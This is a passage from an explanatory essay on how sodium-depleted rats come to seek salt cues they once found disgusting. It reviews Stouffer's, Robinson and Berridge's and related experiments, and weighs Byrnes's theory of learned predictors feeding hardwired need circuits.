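| Water in both | 4 | No | Yes or no | Neither |
| Salt solution, water | 2 | No | Yes | Neither |
| Salt solution, water | 2 | Yes | Yes | Salt |
| Salt solution, water | 2 | Yes | No | Salt |

The main result, in the first two rows, is that rats with identical training went to different compartments depending on whether they lacked sodium. The groups that had only ever drunk water show that depletion alone does not draw rats to stripes or wood chips. The rats that were not depleted preferred the water compartment, which shows that it had been the more rewarding of the two. If the depleted rats had chosen by how rewarding each compartment had been, they would have gone there too.

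Stouffer induced the deficit with 14 days on a low-sodium diet in the first experiment and with furosemide in the second, and found the same preference both times. The size of the deficit also seems to matter. Stouffer estimated it from how much more salt solution each rat drank after the test than in training, and rats with higher estimates generally spent more time in the salt compartment. The estimate accounted for about half of the variation in preference in each experiment.

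The last two rows show rats that learned about salt while they needed it. These rats preferred the salt compartment after only two pairs of days, and they still preferred it after their sodium had recovered and they no longer needed salt. A stored value V(s) would behave the same way. The preference in the first row, by contrast, depends on the rat's state at the time of the test.

Latent learning also seems to be slower, in that rats need more experience to remember salt they have no use for. Rats that had enough sodium during training showed no preference after two pairs of days, but four pairs were enough, though no single experiment compared the two directly. Stouffer takes the result after two pairs as evidence that the salt was not rewarding to these rats.

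In the second experiment, Stouffer reversed the rats' states. All the rats had a week to restore their sodium, followed by one more pair of training days. He then depleted the rats that had not been depleted before and left the others merely thirsty. Each group now preferred the compartment it had not chosen the first time, but only for the first 10 minutes of the test. By then the rats had spent 30 minutes in the box without finding anything to drink, and Stouffer suggests they were learning that the compartments no longer contained any fluid.

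The reversal shows most clearly that a need changes which memory guides the rat's behaviour. The rat learned that one compartment had salt and the other had water when it had enough sodium, and becoming depleted gives it no new information about either. The change in behaviour is possible only if the rat's memories record what was in each compartment and not just how good it was.

### Neurons that respond to a cue for disgusting salt

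In most of these experiments the salt was mild enough for a thirsty rat to drink willingly, so they leave open whether a need can also make a rat seek salt it remembers as disgusting. Stricker and Wilson reported in 1970 that depleted rats that had learned to avoid a salt solution drank as much of it as depleted rats without that training, which suggests that the need can overcome a learned aversion to salt itself. But those rats had the solution in front of them, so its taste, rather than a memory of it, could have overcome the aversion.

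Tindell and colleagues (2009) recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum as rats encountered only a cue for salt they disliked. Inhibiting this region had stopped depleted rats from seeking salt in a familiar context. Bownds (2009), in *"Wanting" what was never "liked"*, a blog post on the study, reports that the neurons fired in response to a cue for sugar but not to a cue for intensely salty fluid. During the rats' first sodium deficit, the neurons began to fire to the salt cue too.

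The rats had no pleasant memory of that salt. They must have remembered that the cue came before a very salty taste, and their new state must have changed the response to that memory. The change was also too sudden to be gradual relearning. Recordings alone cannot show that a rat would act on the change, but Robinson and Berridge later saw a similar reversal in rats' behaviour towards a lever.

### Where in the brain the memory might be

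Wirsig and Grill (1982) tested whether latent learning depends on the neocortex by removing most of it from rats, some before they learned Krieckhaus and Wolf's lever task and some afterwards. According to Stouffer, neither operation disrupted the latent learning. The rats that had the operation after training provide the stronger evidence, because a memory stored only in the removed tissue would have disappeared. Rats that had the operation before training might have learned the task in a different way to compensate for the damage.

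Wirsig and Grill's rats had lost most of their neocortex but still had several structures that could have held the memory. The operation spared the rearmost part of the cortex, including the entorhinal cortex, which is the main route from the rest of the cortex to the hippocampus. The hippocampus is important for many kinds of memory, and the amygdala can also store what an animal has learned. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the memory lies in the brainstem or the hypothalamus.

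Removing even more of the cortex leaves the appetite itself largely intact. *Sodium appetite in rats after neocortical ablation* (Wolf, DiCara and Braun, 1970) found that rats without any neocortex drank more salt solution when depleted of sodium, although the increase was somewhat smaller or later than in intact rats. When the researchers gave them a hormone that acts like aldosterone, the increase was normal. But the rats were given salt to drink, so the experiment didn't test whether they could remember where to find it. A memory test in rats lacking both neocortex and hippocampus would be more informative.

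Some evidence points to the hippocampus. Owen and Butler (1980) cut the fimbria-fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus with regions below the cortex. Sodium-depleted rats then pressed the lever no more than rats with enough sodium. But both groups pressed more than usual. Damage to this pathway is known to make rats press more in general, which could have hidden a difference between the groups. This is one reason Stouffer measured the time rats spent in a compartment instead of counting presses.

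With that measure, Stouffer found that latent learning about salt needs the entorhinal cortex and the dorsal (upper) hippocampus. Cutting the fimbria-fornix did not prevent this learning, but it did prevent the rats from learning to prefer a compartment where the drink had been rewarding. The two kinds of preference in the table therefore seem to depend on partly different pathways. Stouffer's result is also compatible with Wirsig and Grill's, because their operation left the entorhinal cortex in place.

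Stouffer then temporarily inactivated the ventral (lower) hippocampus of sodium-depleted rats during the test. They preferred the water compartment, just as rats with enough sodium do. He concludes that the ventral hippocampus uses information about the deficit to retrieve the memory of salt. If so, it is one of the places where the innate signal of a need connects with what the rat has learned. It is uncertain how general this is. In mazes like Blodgett's, rats with hippocampal damage still benefited from exploring beforehand, so the brain may store different kinds of latent knowledge in different places.

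## The Dead Sea salt experiment

The recordings from the ventral pallidum did not show whether a rat would act on a cue for disgusting salt. To test this, Robinson and Berridge taught rats to avoid a lever that came before a squirt of very strong brine, then showed them the same lever during their first sodium deficit.

### Teaching rats to avoid a lever

The brine was 9 per cent sodium chloride, or 1.5 molar, about three times as salty as seawater. The Dead Sea has the same concentration of sodium chloride, plus about 20 per cent of other salts that the researchers left out. Rats usually will not drink anything this salty, so the researchers put it straight into their mouths through an implanted tube. The rats gaped, as they do at other disgusting tastes.

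The twelve female rats learned about three levers. One slid out of the wall with a sound such as a tone, and brine followed. Another came out of the opposite wall with a different sound, and a pleasant 17 per cent sugar solution followed. Nothing followed the third lever. The solutions arrived regardless of what the rat did. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

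After at least 50 pairings, the researchers tested the rats on day 11, when their sodium levels were normal. They then injected the rats with furosemide and DOCA and tested them again on day 13. In the first half of each test, the levers appeared ten times without any solution. The solutions followed the levers only in the second half. So during the first half of the day 13 test, the rats were short of sodium but had not yet tasted the brine in that state.

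### The lever's first appearance

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared after depletion. Within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it, and they pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Most rats approached even from some distance away, then stayed within 8 centimetres of the lever. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever emerged, presumably because the location was also part of the cue. If depletion had no effect, a change in approach this large would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time, and a change in nibbling or pressing this large about 1 per cent of the time.

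The rats approached the sugar lever about as much as before. They also kept ignoring the lever that predicted nothing, so depletion had not made them more interested in levers in general.

The learned cue had therefore changed from repulsive to attractive before the rats tasted the brine again. If they had relied on a stored value, like the −10 in the earlier example, they would have stayed at the far wall until they had another taste and found it good.

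### Tasting the brine again

Towards the end of the lever's appearances, more than 80 per cent of the rats also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws, as rats do at pleasant tastes, although their mouths were empty. Robinson and Berridge explain the rats' approach to the lever by *incentive salience*, Berridge's term for the "wanting" that makes a cue attractive, as distinct from pleasure in the outcome. The signs of wanting and pleasure appeared together, so the experiment does not show whether one could have changed without the other.

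In the second half of the test, the brine followed the lever again. The rats' pleasant reactions to the brine were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day and six times as frequent as their reactions to the lever alone. Disgust reactions fell to less than half their earlier level but did not disappear. Tasting the brine as something good did not make the lever more attractive. The attraction may already have been as strong as this test could measure, but the rats evidently did not need to taste the brine as good to be attracted to the lever.

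That night the researchers checked the appetite in the usual way, by letting the rats drink 3 per cent saline in their home cages. The rats drank 20.67 millilitres, compared with 2.67 when their sodium was normal. The larger amount contains about 10.6 milliequivalents of sodium, seven times what the rats in Rowland's example lost after furosemide and three times what those rats then drank. The two drugs together had evidently produced a very strong appetite. A milder, natural deficit might have changed the rats' behaviour toward the lever less dramatically.

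The rats then had five days of free access to salt, and on day 18 they saw the levers once more without any solution. Now that they had enough sodium, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever. They had last tasted the 9 per cent brine on day 13, when they liked it, so if they were relying on a stored value, that experience should have made the lever more attractive. The reversal also makes it unlikely that the rats had simply been losing their fear of the lever over time. The pleasant tastings on day 13 may have left some trace, which would explain why avoidance returned only in part, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

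### Other explanations of the change

The argument depends on the rats never having been sodium-deficient before. This is an inference from their diet, since nobody had monitored their sodium levels from birth. But the inference is safe, and even a rat that had once been slightly low on sodium would never have tasted 9 per cent brine in that condition.

A more serious possibility is that the sugar lever helped make the salt lever attractive. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a rat that has learned to approach one metal lever may find it easier to see another as attractive. Three-quarters of the rats had also taken part in a preliminary test in which a fourth lever signalled a sugar pellet. The rats were indifferent to the control lever, so this training was not enough to make a lever attractive, but it might have been necessary. A group trained only with the salt lever would show whether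 rats respond the same way without first learning to approach a lever.

Sodium depletion might also have made the rats less averse to bad tastes in general, as Yameng Zhang's depleted mice tolerated quinine. None of the three levers predicted an unpleasant taste other than salt, and a lever that came before quinine would have tested this possibility directly. Greater tolerance could explain why the rats stopped avoiding the salt lever, but it hardly explains why they rushed to it and gnawed it, since the neurons that produce tolerance in mice never made a mouse start to drink. Krieckhaus and Wolf's depleted rats also pressed much less for potassium or calcium than for sodium.

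Twelve rats are enough to establish that the change can happen, because the researchers compared each rat with itself and nearly all of them changed in the same direction. But twelve is too few for finer conclusions, such as whether the effect differs between kinds of rat. When a lever signals food in a dish, some rats go to the lever and others go to the dish. Robinson and Berridge found that the salt lever attracted both kinds equally, but with so few rats of each kind they could easily have missed a difference.

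No other laboratory appears to have published a direct repeat of the lever experiment. *Context-driven Salt Seeking Test (Rats)* (Chang and Smith, 2018), from Dartmouth College, describes the most similar method. Hungry rats learn that one compartment contains 3 per cent saline and another contains sugar solution. Artificial flavourings help them tell the two apart. After eight days of training, the rats explore both compartments for 20 minutes with neither salt nor sugar in the bottles. They then train for four more days, receive a furosemide injection, and explore again 48 hours later, still without salt or sugar. In this second test, a group of 19 male rats spent more time in the salt compartment and less in the sugar compartment than in the first test.

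The result supports the main claim with a different kind of cue and in the other sex. It is weaker evidence of a reversal, because these rats had drunk the saline voluntarily, though less of it than the sugar solution. There is no sign that they dreaded the compartment where they found it. The laboratory is also not entirely independent, because Smith had worked with Berridge on the earlier recordings from the ventral pallidum.

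### When strong salt puts rats off for weeks

Another experiment suggests that an unpleasant experience with brine should be hard to overcome. In *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014) gave rats only 2 per cent saline to drink for 24 hours. A week later, these rats preferred water to 0.9 per cent saline, while rats without the experience strongly preferred the saline. The difference was still there after 35 days. In further tests, the rats that had drunk the brine preferred water even to a 0.0125 per cent salt solution. They liked sugar solution as much as the other rats did.

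A day without water, or a day of very salty food with water available, had no such effect. Greenwood's team think the rats had learned to associate the taste of salt with feeling ill, perhaps because the brine upset their stomachs, but the team did not test this. They also injected the rats with angiotensin II to see whether it would overcome the aversion. The rats drank more in total, but those that had once drunk brine took more water and less saline than the others.

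Despite its title, the study measured preference, not sodium appetite, because the rats had enough sodium throughout. Angiotensin II alone does not reproduce a deficit, since other signals determine whether it causes thirst or salt appetite. Greenwood and colleagues' result therefore does not contradict the lever experiment. It may even make that experiment more impressive, if 50 or more squirts of much stronger brine had caused a similar aversion that depletion then overcame.

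The comparison is uncertain because the squirts were brief, whereas Greenwood's rats had to drink brine all day and took in far more salt, so their aversion might have been stronger. Depleting them of sodium would show whether the need could overcome that aversion. Stricker and Wilson found that depleted rats drink salt they have learned to avoid, which suggests that it would.

### Brain activity during the change

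To find out which parts of the brain respond to the lever, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos in 21 other rats. One group saw the salt lever while depleted of sodium, but got no brine. Another tasted 3 per cent saline while depleted, a third was depleted but received neither lever nor salt, and a control group had normal sodium. The table shows the increases over the control group, with the p-value in parentheses. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05. A dash marks a comparison with no reported figure.

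| Region | Salt lever while depleted | Depletion alone | Taste of salt while depleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens, front half of medial shell | 1,700% (0.004) | – | over 550% (0.043) |
| Nucleus accumbens, rear half of medial shell | about threefold (0.039) | – | over 325% (0.039) |
| Nucleus accumbens, core | large, size not given (0.035) | over 500% (0.025) | over 525% (0.025) |
| Ventral pallidum, front half | over 600% (0.006) | – | over 262% (0.058) |
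| Ventral pallidum, rear half | – | – | over 318% (0.050) |
| Ventral tegmental area | over 450% (0.033) | – | – |
| Infralimbic cortex | over 550% (0.021) | over 250% (0.010) | over 195% (0.089) |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | over 333% (0.111) | – | – |

The increase in the orbitofrontal cortex was not significant, although the paper's summary lists the region with the others. Depletion alone seemed to raise Fos threefold in the lateral hypothalamus, but this was not significant either (p = 0.162). Tasting salt seemed to reduce activity in both regions, but neither reduction was significant.

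The percentages are rough. The paper describes the change in drinking from 2.67 to 20.67 millilitres as a 775 per cent increase, but that figure is the ratio of the two amounts. The Fos figures may have been calculated the same way. The largest is 1,700 per cent, yet the paper's discussion describes rises of up to tenfold.

The groups were also very small. Several of the comparisons have five degrees of freedom, which in an ordinary test of two groups means seven rats in total. Testing many regions also makes a false positive more likely. A common, strict correction is to divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. After this correction for the seven regions in the lever column, only the front of the medial shell and the front of the ventral pallidum remain significant.

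Robinson and Berridge attribute the strongest activity to the combination of lever and sodium deficit, but they do not describe a group of rats that saw the salt lever while their sodium was normal. A cue for something disgusting might activate some of these regions by itself. Depletion alone produced a large increase in the accumbens core, so the lever may have added little there.

Fos mapping shows which regions were active, but not which ones caused the rats to approach. There is better evidence for the ventral pallidum, since inhibiting it reduced salt seeking in depleted rats. Neuronline's *Adaptive Behavior Without New Learning* reports that Chang, Smith and their colleagues got this effect only when they inhibited the front and centre of the region, not the rear. The part needed for salt seeking therefore overlaps with the part where Fos rose when the rats saw the lever.

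### Whether dopamine drives the change

The rise in Fos in the ventral tegmental area, the brain's main source of dopamine, fits Robinson and Berridge's view that the dopamine system helps make the cue attractive. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, which recorded the activity of the area's dopamine neurons in six rats, provides some support. A taste of 0.3 molar saline pushed the neurons' activity below its resting level when the rats had enough sodium, but when the rats were depleted, the same taste raised it higher than sugar had. Depletion without salt did not raise Fos in the midbrain, which suggests that the neurons respond to salt when it arrives and not to the deficit itself.

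These recordings cannot show how the neurons respond to a cue for salt, because the same five-second tone came before both solutions and sugar followed it three times out of four. The depleted rats licked somewhat more during the tone, but they could not have known that salt was coming.

Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) did test such a cue, and their result is hard to reconcile with the dopamine explanation. They measured rapid dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, which the taste of salt triggers only in sodium-depleted rats. Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman (2018) recount in *Parallels and Overlap* that this happened even at the rats' first taste of strong saline. But a cue for the saline triggered no dopamine release, even after depletion, if the rats had learned about it only when they had enough sodium. If they had learned about it while depleted, it did trigger release, but only when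 they were depleted again.

So the dopamine response to the taste changed at once, but the response to the cue changed only after the rats had experienced salt as something good. The lever became attractive without that experience. The two findings are compatible if the attraction does not depend on these brief bursts of dopamine. Fos could still have risen in the ventral tegmental area, because the area also contains other kinds of neurons and because Fos builds up over an hour or more rather than tracking a response that lasts seconds. Alternatively, Robinson and Berridge's levers, which the rats could approach and gnaw, may have engaged the dopamine system more than Cone and colleagues' cue did. Measuring dopamine release as depleted rats first see the salt lever would help decide between these explanations.

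Experiments on the ventral tegmental area and the nucleus accumbens have not shown that salt intake depends on dopamine from this pathway. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change salt drinking, although it reduced water drinking. Shutting down the whole nucleus accumbens reduced how often rats started drinking salt, but each bout lasted about as long as usual. *Phasic Stimulation of Midbrain Dopamine Neuron Activity Reduces Salt Consumption* reports that exciting the dopamine neurons of sodium-depleted mice made them eat less of the saltiest of three jellies. All of these animals had salt in front of them, however, and dopamine might matter more when an animal has only a cue to guide it.

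## How a fixed circuit can find a learned concept

The salt lever became attractive before the rats had tasted brine as something good, so the circuits that respond to a sodium deficit must have used what the rats had learned about the lever. Byrnes proposes that small learning circuits make this connection. Each learns to predict one hardwired signal, such as the taste of salt, from whatever the animal is perceiving or thinking, and sends its prediction to the hardwired part of the brain. He presents this as a hypothesis, and writes in *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (2022, revised 2024) that he has worked through the algorithm in his head but not simulated it, and that he has no conclusive proof. Asterisk's essay is sympathetic but calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

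### Two subsystems with predictors between them

In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part's contents are learned during the animal's life. His *Learning Subsystem* includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, which make up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. The world model develops in this subsystem, which starts with random connection strengths and produces nothing useful until experience adjusts them. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains rules from the genome. Byrnes compares them to the lines in a company's tax software that attach a particular form if the company has an office in Texas.

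The rule for salt would be to issue positive valence when the body is short of sodium and the taste of salt is about to arrive. Valence is the signal that makes an animal pursue or drop what it is perceiving or considering. The current thought persists and can control behaviour when valence is positive, but another thought replaces it when valence is negative.

The hard part of the rule is "about to arrive". The brainstem has its own taste area, separate from the one in the cortex, but only the world model represents the lever. Byrnes therefore suggests that trained predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, link the two subsystems.

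Flinching is an example of this kind of learning. If a golfer often hears "Fore!" half a second before a ball hits them in the face, they will soon flinch at the shout, although humans did not evolve a reflex to that word. In *The short-term predictor* (revised 2026), Byrnes explains this with a circuit that receives many signals from elsewhere in the brain and learns which ones tend to come just before a blow.

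### Training a salt predictor

Consider again the rat whose world model happens to represent the lever by cells 12, 340 and 871. These cells fire when the lever slides out. They connect to the salt predictor, as many other cells do, but at first the connections are too weak to have any effect, so the predictor's output, p, is 0. After eight seconds the lever retracts and brine flows into the rat's mouth. The taste receptors fire, and the brainstem relays this to the predictor as a ground-truth signal, s, which is 1 if there is salt on the tongue and 0 if there is not. The predictor then strengthens its connections from the cells that were active just before the salt arrived. Suppose that each pairing moves p a fifth of the way towards s:

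p ← p + 0.2 × (s − p)

The predictor's output for the lever is 0.2 after one pairing, 0.36 after two and about 0.89 after ten. If the three cells contribute equally, each connection has a strength of about 0.3 after ten pairings. The predictor now responds to the lever alone. Byrnes thinks it responds as soon as the lever appears because the rat's brain is in much the same state then as eight seconds later, just before the brine arrives.

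In the rat's littermate, cells 55, 90 and 604 represent the lever, and the same rule strengthens the connections from those cells. The genome only has to specify which signal trains the predictor and where the predictor's output goes, not which cells represent the lever in either rat.

The rule also weakens misleading connections. Some cells in the world model probably respond to any metal lever, so they fire for both the sugar lever and the control lever. If they cause the predictor to predict salt when none comes, s is 0 and their connections weaken. The predictor comes to rely on features that distinguish the salt lever, such as its sound and its side of the box.

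Most importantly, the salt predictor's training does not depend on whether the rat likes the brine. Fifty disgusting squirts made the stored value V(s) strongly negative, but the predictor learned only that the squirts were salty, so it predicts salt as accurately as it would have if the rat had enjoyed them.

In this example, p falls too quickly to match the experiment. After fifty pairings p is almost exactly 1, but ten appearances of the lever without brine would reduce it to about 0.11. The rats were still responding strongly towards the end of ten such appearances. Byrnes allows for predictors that correct false alarms more slowly than misses. If each false alarm moved p only 2 per cent of the way towards 0, p would still be about 0.82 after ten.

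### One prediction, two responses

The need circuit can now combine the prediction of salt, p, with the body's need for sodium. Suppose it multiplies p by g, which is −1 when the rat has enough sodium and +2 when it is depleted. After ten pairings, the lever's valence is about −0.9 in the first state and +1.8 in the second. Depletion makes the lever attractive instead of repulsive, even though p is still 0.89 and no learned connection has changed. The control lever, which does not predict salt, has a valence of 0 in both states, and the rats did ignore it in both.

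Nobody has measured g or shown that the brain multiplies in this way. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* cites earlier work suggesting that the effects of taste and bodily state add together. But adding the same amount to everything would not explain the lever experiment. If depletion added 2.7, the salt lever's value would rise from −0.9 to +1.8, but the control lever's would rise from 0 to +2.7, making it more attractive than the salt lever. The need must change the response to salt specifically, either by multiplication or by a rule that adds value only when the rat expects salt.

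The example also leaves out the valence predictor, the most important predictor in Byrnes's framework. He thinks it occupies perhaps a fifth of a rodent's extended striatum (the striatum and some related regions), whereas a single predictor for something like salt takes up a tiny fraction of 1 per cent. The hardwired circuits usually receive no better information than the valence predictor's estimate, so they use it as the actual valence. This keeps a person motivated while walking upstairs to fetch a warm sweater, because the valence predictor responds positively to the plan before the warmth arrives.

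The valence predictor's estimate for the salt lever would be strongly negative, because brine had always been unpleasant. Byrnes suggests that the need circuit overrides that estimate when the salt predictor is active and the body lacks sodium. He adds that real circuits may take a weighted average of the estimate and the response to salt. With an estimate of −0.9 and a response of +1.8, the lever would become attractive only if the response had more than a third of the weight. This could explain why a mild deficit might reduce a rat's avoidance of the lever without making the rat approach it.

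It is still unclear why the rat gnaws a lever that does nothing. In a comment on his earlier post *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes suggests that positive valence strengthens whatever the rat is thinking of at that moment. In the wild, good things usually result from what an animal is doing, so this would normally help. In the experiment, the rat is attending to the lever because it has just appeared, and attending to a lever is close to going over and nibbling it. Other rats might be attending to the dish where the food arrives, which could explain why some go there instead.

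### Changed predictions and changed responses

The lever's change in value is an example of revaluation, in which something becomes worth more or less to an animal when the animal's bodily state changes. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes describes two ways this can happen. The predictors' output can change because they also receive signals about the body's state, or their output can stay the same while the hardwired circuit responds to it differently.

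The prediction can change only if the animal has had relevant experience. Suppose a rat has drunk salt solution during a deficit and enjoyed it. Its valence predictor has then received signals of the deficit along with the expectation of salt, and can learn that the combination is good. In the next deficit, the predictor assigns a high value to anything that leads to salt. This would fit the rats in Cone and colleagues' study that learned about a salt cue while depleted.

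Byrnes thinks the lever experiment mainly involved a changed response, as in the worked example, since the rats had no experience from which to learn that brine is good in a deficit. But he is not certain, because the rats may occasionally have been slightly short of sodium, and their food tasted slightly salty. The valence predictor might have learned from this that salt is good in a deficit and generalized to brine.

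That would be a large generalisation, from traces of salt in food to 9 per cent brine and from a trivial shortage to a severe one. The fifty squirts of disgusting brine do not rule it out, because the rats had enough sodium when they tasted them. A better test would be to repeat the experiment with rats that had received a steady infusion of sodium since weaning. If those rats also rushed to the lever, a changed response would be a much more likely explanation than generalisation.

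Byrnes's 2020 post did not distinguish these two possibilities. It asked how the hardwired part of the brain could detect that the cortex was imagining the taste of salt, and considered three answers:

- The cortex constantly predicts all its inputs, so the genome could include a connection that carries its prediction for the salt taste.
- The hardwired circuits could reward the cortex for sending a signal along a special output whenever the rat tastes salt. Byrnes doubted this because the cortex might learn to send the signal whenever the rat needed salt, even if the rat was thinking of something else.
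- A separate learning circuit, probably in the amygdala, could use the taste of salt as a ground-truth signal and learn which patterns in the cortex come before it. This was his favourite.

Byrnes has since withdrawn the post, and a notice at the top warns of many mistakes and directs readers to the 2024 post. He still holds the idea of a separately trained predictor, but has changed his mind about where it is and why the rats nibbled the lever. He also finds the objection to the special output less compelling. The rats had time to develop an appetite between the injections and the test, so both posts are wrong to say that their behaviour changed almost instantly, though the argument does not depend on this.

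### Whether the cortex learns from scratch

Byrnes's framework assumes that the cortex learns from scratch, that the brain has many separate predictors, and that a hardwired path carries valence back to the learning part of the brain. The first assumption explains why the brain would need a salt predictor. If the cortex learns from scratch, the genome cannot specify which cortical cells will come to represent salt, so it cannot connect the need circuit directly to them.

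Some anatomical evidence supports this premise. Asterisk's essay cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if those regions contained many specialised innate rules and the cortex contained a more general learning system. Byrnes also points out that taste, vision and smell each have one pathway to the learning part of the brain and another to the hardwired part. The second pathway would be largely redundant if innate circuits could use what the cortex represents.

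But both findings are indirect, because they show that the brainstem contains a lot of innate machinery without showing that the cortex contains none. There is also evidence that the cortex has an innate map of tastes. According to *Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses*, imaging studies have found that sweet, salty, bitter and umami tastes activate different areas of the taste cortex. In an optogenetic experiment it describes, researchers stimulated the sweet area whenever a mouse entered one side of a box, and the mouse came to prefer that side. *The Insula and Taste Learning* reports that stimulating the bitter area made mice avoid a place. In a drinking task, stimulating these areas could override the taste in the mouse's mouth.

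*Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* describes work by Wang and colleagues, who found that sweet cortex connects to the basolateral amygdala and bitter cortex to the central amygdala. Activating the sweet connection made mice lick more water, and activating the bitter one made them lick less.

If the cortex has a similar innate area for salt, the lever experiment has a simpler explanation. The rat would learn to associate the lever with salt, so seeing the lever would activate the salt area, and a hardwired connection would carry that activity to the need circuit. Only the salt cells, not the lever cells, would be labeled from birth. This resembles the first answer in Byrnes's 2020 post. He later became more confident that it was wrong, partly because he thinks the cortex's output cells do not carry that kind of signal.

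The evidence for an innate map is disputed. *The Insula and Taste Learning* suggests that the stimulation may also have activated nearby areas that represent pleasantness or control internal organs. The review also notes that mice with a genetic defect in sweet taste still come to prefer sugar to water, so a preference for sugar can also develop from its effects in the body.

In *Neural coding in gustatory cortex reflects consumption decisions*, Raymond, Chapman and colleagues (2026) recorded from many cells in the taste cortex of mice before and after the mice learned to avoid sodium chloride. About as many cells responded to salt afterwards, and about as strongly, but the overall pattern of activity changed. A predictor that kept learning could adapt to a changing pattern, whereas a fixed connection might become less accurate. But if a small set of cells responds to salt throughout life,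 a fixed connection from those cells would work well enough. The experiment shows that learning affects how the cortex represents salt, but doesn't show that the representation starts without any innate structure.

A reader of Byrnes's post on short-term predictors raised a milder objection, that the genome might set some of a predictor's starting connections so that it worked a little from birth. The reader also doubted that newborn opossums, which climb to the pouch and find a teat after less than two weeks' gestation, rely only on the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes replied that infant rats without a cortex appear to suckle normally, and that some preset connections would make little difference to his theory. He is right about the salt lever, because a predictor with preset connections would still have to learn about levers.

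### Whether there are many separate predictors

A single estimate of how good or bad things are would not let the need circuit distinguish predicted salt from predicted sugar. Byrnes's account therefore requires at least one predictor specifically for salt, and he proposes that the brain has dozens to hundreds of predictors, including ones for goosebumps, freezing and the release of stress hormones. Each would have its own ground-truth signal and its own output to the hypothalamus or brainstem.

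Fruit flies have a similar arrangement. Asterisk's essay reports that they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learned associations. In mammals, Byrnes expects the predictors to be in parts of the amygdala, the lateral septum and the shell of the nucleus accumbens. He cites a 2023 study by Lischinsky and colleagues in which two groups of amygdala cells, already distinct in the embryo, had different connections and became active in very different situations. The Max Planck Society's *Thirst and hunger neurons* (2025) reports that the amygdala also has separate groups of neurons for thirst and hunger.

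For salt, *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* describes strong connections from the brainstem's taste and visceral areas to the central amygdala and the BNST. These connections could carry the ground-truth signal to a predictor.

However, none of these studies identifies a salt predictor. Neurons that influence drinking when an animal is thirsty might be part of the need circuit and not predict anything. A salt predictor should respond to the salt lever but not the sugar lever, and should do so in much the same way whether or not the rat lacks sodium. The ventral pallidum neurons that Tindell and colleagues recorded don't fit, because they responded to the salt cue only after sodium depletion. They look more like neurons that receive the combined result of prediction and need.

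Robinson and Berridge's Fos measurements do not settle the question either. Fos rose most in the accumbens shell, one of the places where Byrnes expects to find these predictors. If the salt predictor is there, some cells in the shell should respond just as strongly to the lever in rats with normal sodium, but the experiment did not include that group.

Byrnes has also repeatedly changed his mind about where the predictors are. He favoured the amygdala in 2020, then the medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum, and later a circuit that includes the anterior insula, part of the cortex involved in taste. He now puts most of them in the extended striatum, with a few perhaps in the cortex. Some revision is reasonable for a developing theory, but it shows that the anatomical evidence does not yet clearly favour one location. This uncertainty also makes the premise hard to disprove, since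 failing to find the predictors in one region would not rule out the others.

### Whether a hardwired path leads back

The prediction can affect behaviour only if it reaches the need circuit and the circuit's response then reaches the learning part of the brain. The prediction could plausibly meet the two hormonal signals of sodium need in the BNST, where those signals seem to combine. Cánovas, Zuker and colleagues (2025) traced the circuit for the attraction to sweet taste from neurons in the amygdala to the BNST, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain ‘Dial’ That Controls Urge to Eat Discovered*. The Zuckerman Institute, which announced the study, reports that the BNST controls consumption and that the weight-loss drug semaglutide acts on neurons there. If amygdala cells can also carry a prediction of salt, a similar pathway could bring it to the need circuit.

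Signals could travel from the need circuit to the learning part of the brain by more than one route. The BNST connects to the ventral tegmental area, and *Sodium Homeostasis, a Balance Necessary for Life* describes another connection to that area from the pre-locus coeruleus, where the prodynorphin neurons are. *Signal Transduction of Mineralocorticoid and Angiotensin II Receptors in the Central Control* adds that the BNST connects to the amygdala, the lateral hypothalamus and part of the thalamus. In 2026 the Florey reported links between these three regions and the BNST neurons that influence salt appetite only during a deficit. However, the existence of these connections does not show that they carry valence.

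The BNST belongs to the extended amygdala, part of which Byrnes expects to contain learned predictors, so predictors and innate circuits may lie side by side there. That would be compatible with the algorithm, but to tell the two apart, researchers would have to test whether particular cells change with learning.

Stouffer's work suggests that the ventral hippocampus uses the sodium deficit to retrieve the memory of salt. In Byrnes's account, the deficit does not have to affect the memory. But inactivating the region may simply have prevented the rats from remembering the salt, which would also explain Stouffer's result. The salt predictor would then have had nothing to respond to, and the thirsty rats would have relied on their memory of the more rewarding water. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by recording whether the hippocampus represents the salt compartment differently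 when the rat is depleted.

The evidence about dopamine is the hardest for Byrnes to explain. He thinks that dopamine neurons carry the signal that trains the valence predictor, either the correct value or the error in the estimate. The first time a rat sees a salt cue while depleted, the predictor's estimate should be low and the actual valence high, so there should be a burst of dopamine. Cone and colleagues found none in the nucleus accumbens of rats that had learned about the cue while they had enough sodium. Their cue may not have activated the salt predictor, or the dopamine may have gone to a part of the striatum they did not measure. If neither is true, the valence that draws a rat to the lever must reach the rest of the brain by some other route, and Byrnes would have to give up or revise the role he assigns to dopamine.

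## Competing explanations of the sudden change in value

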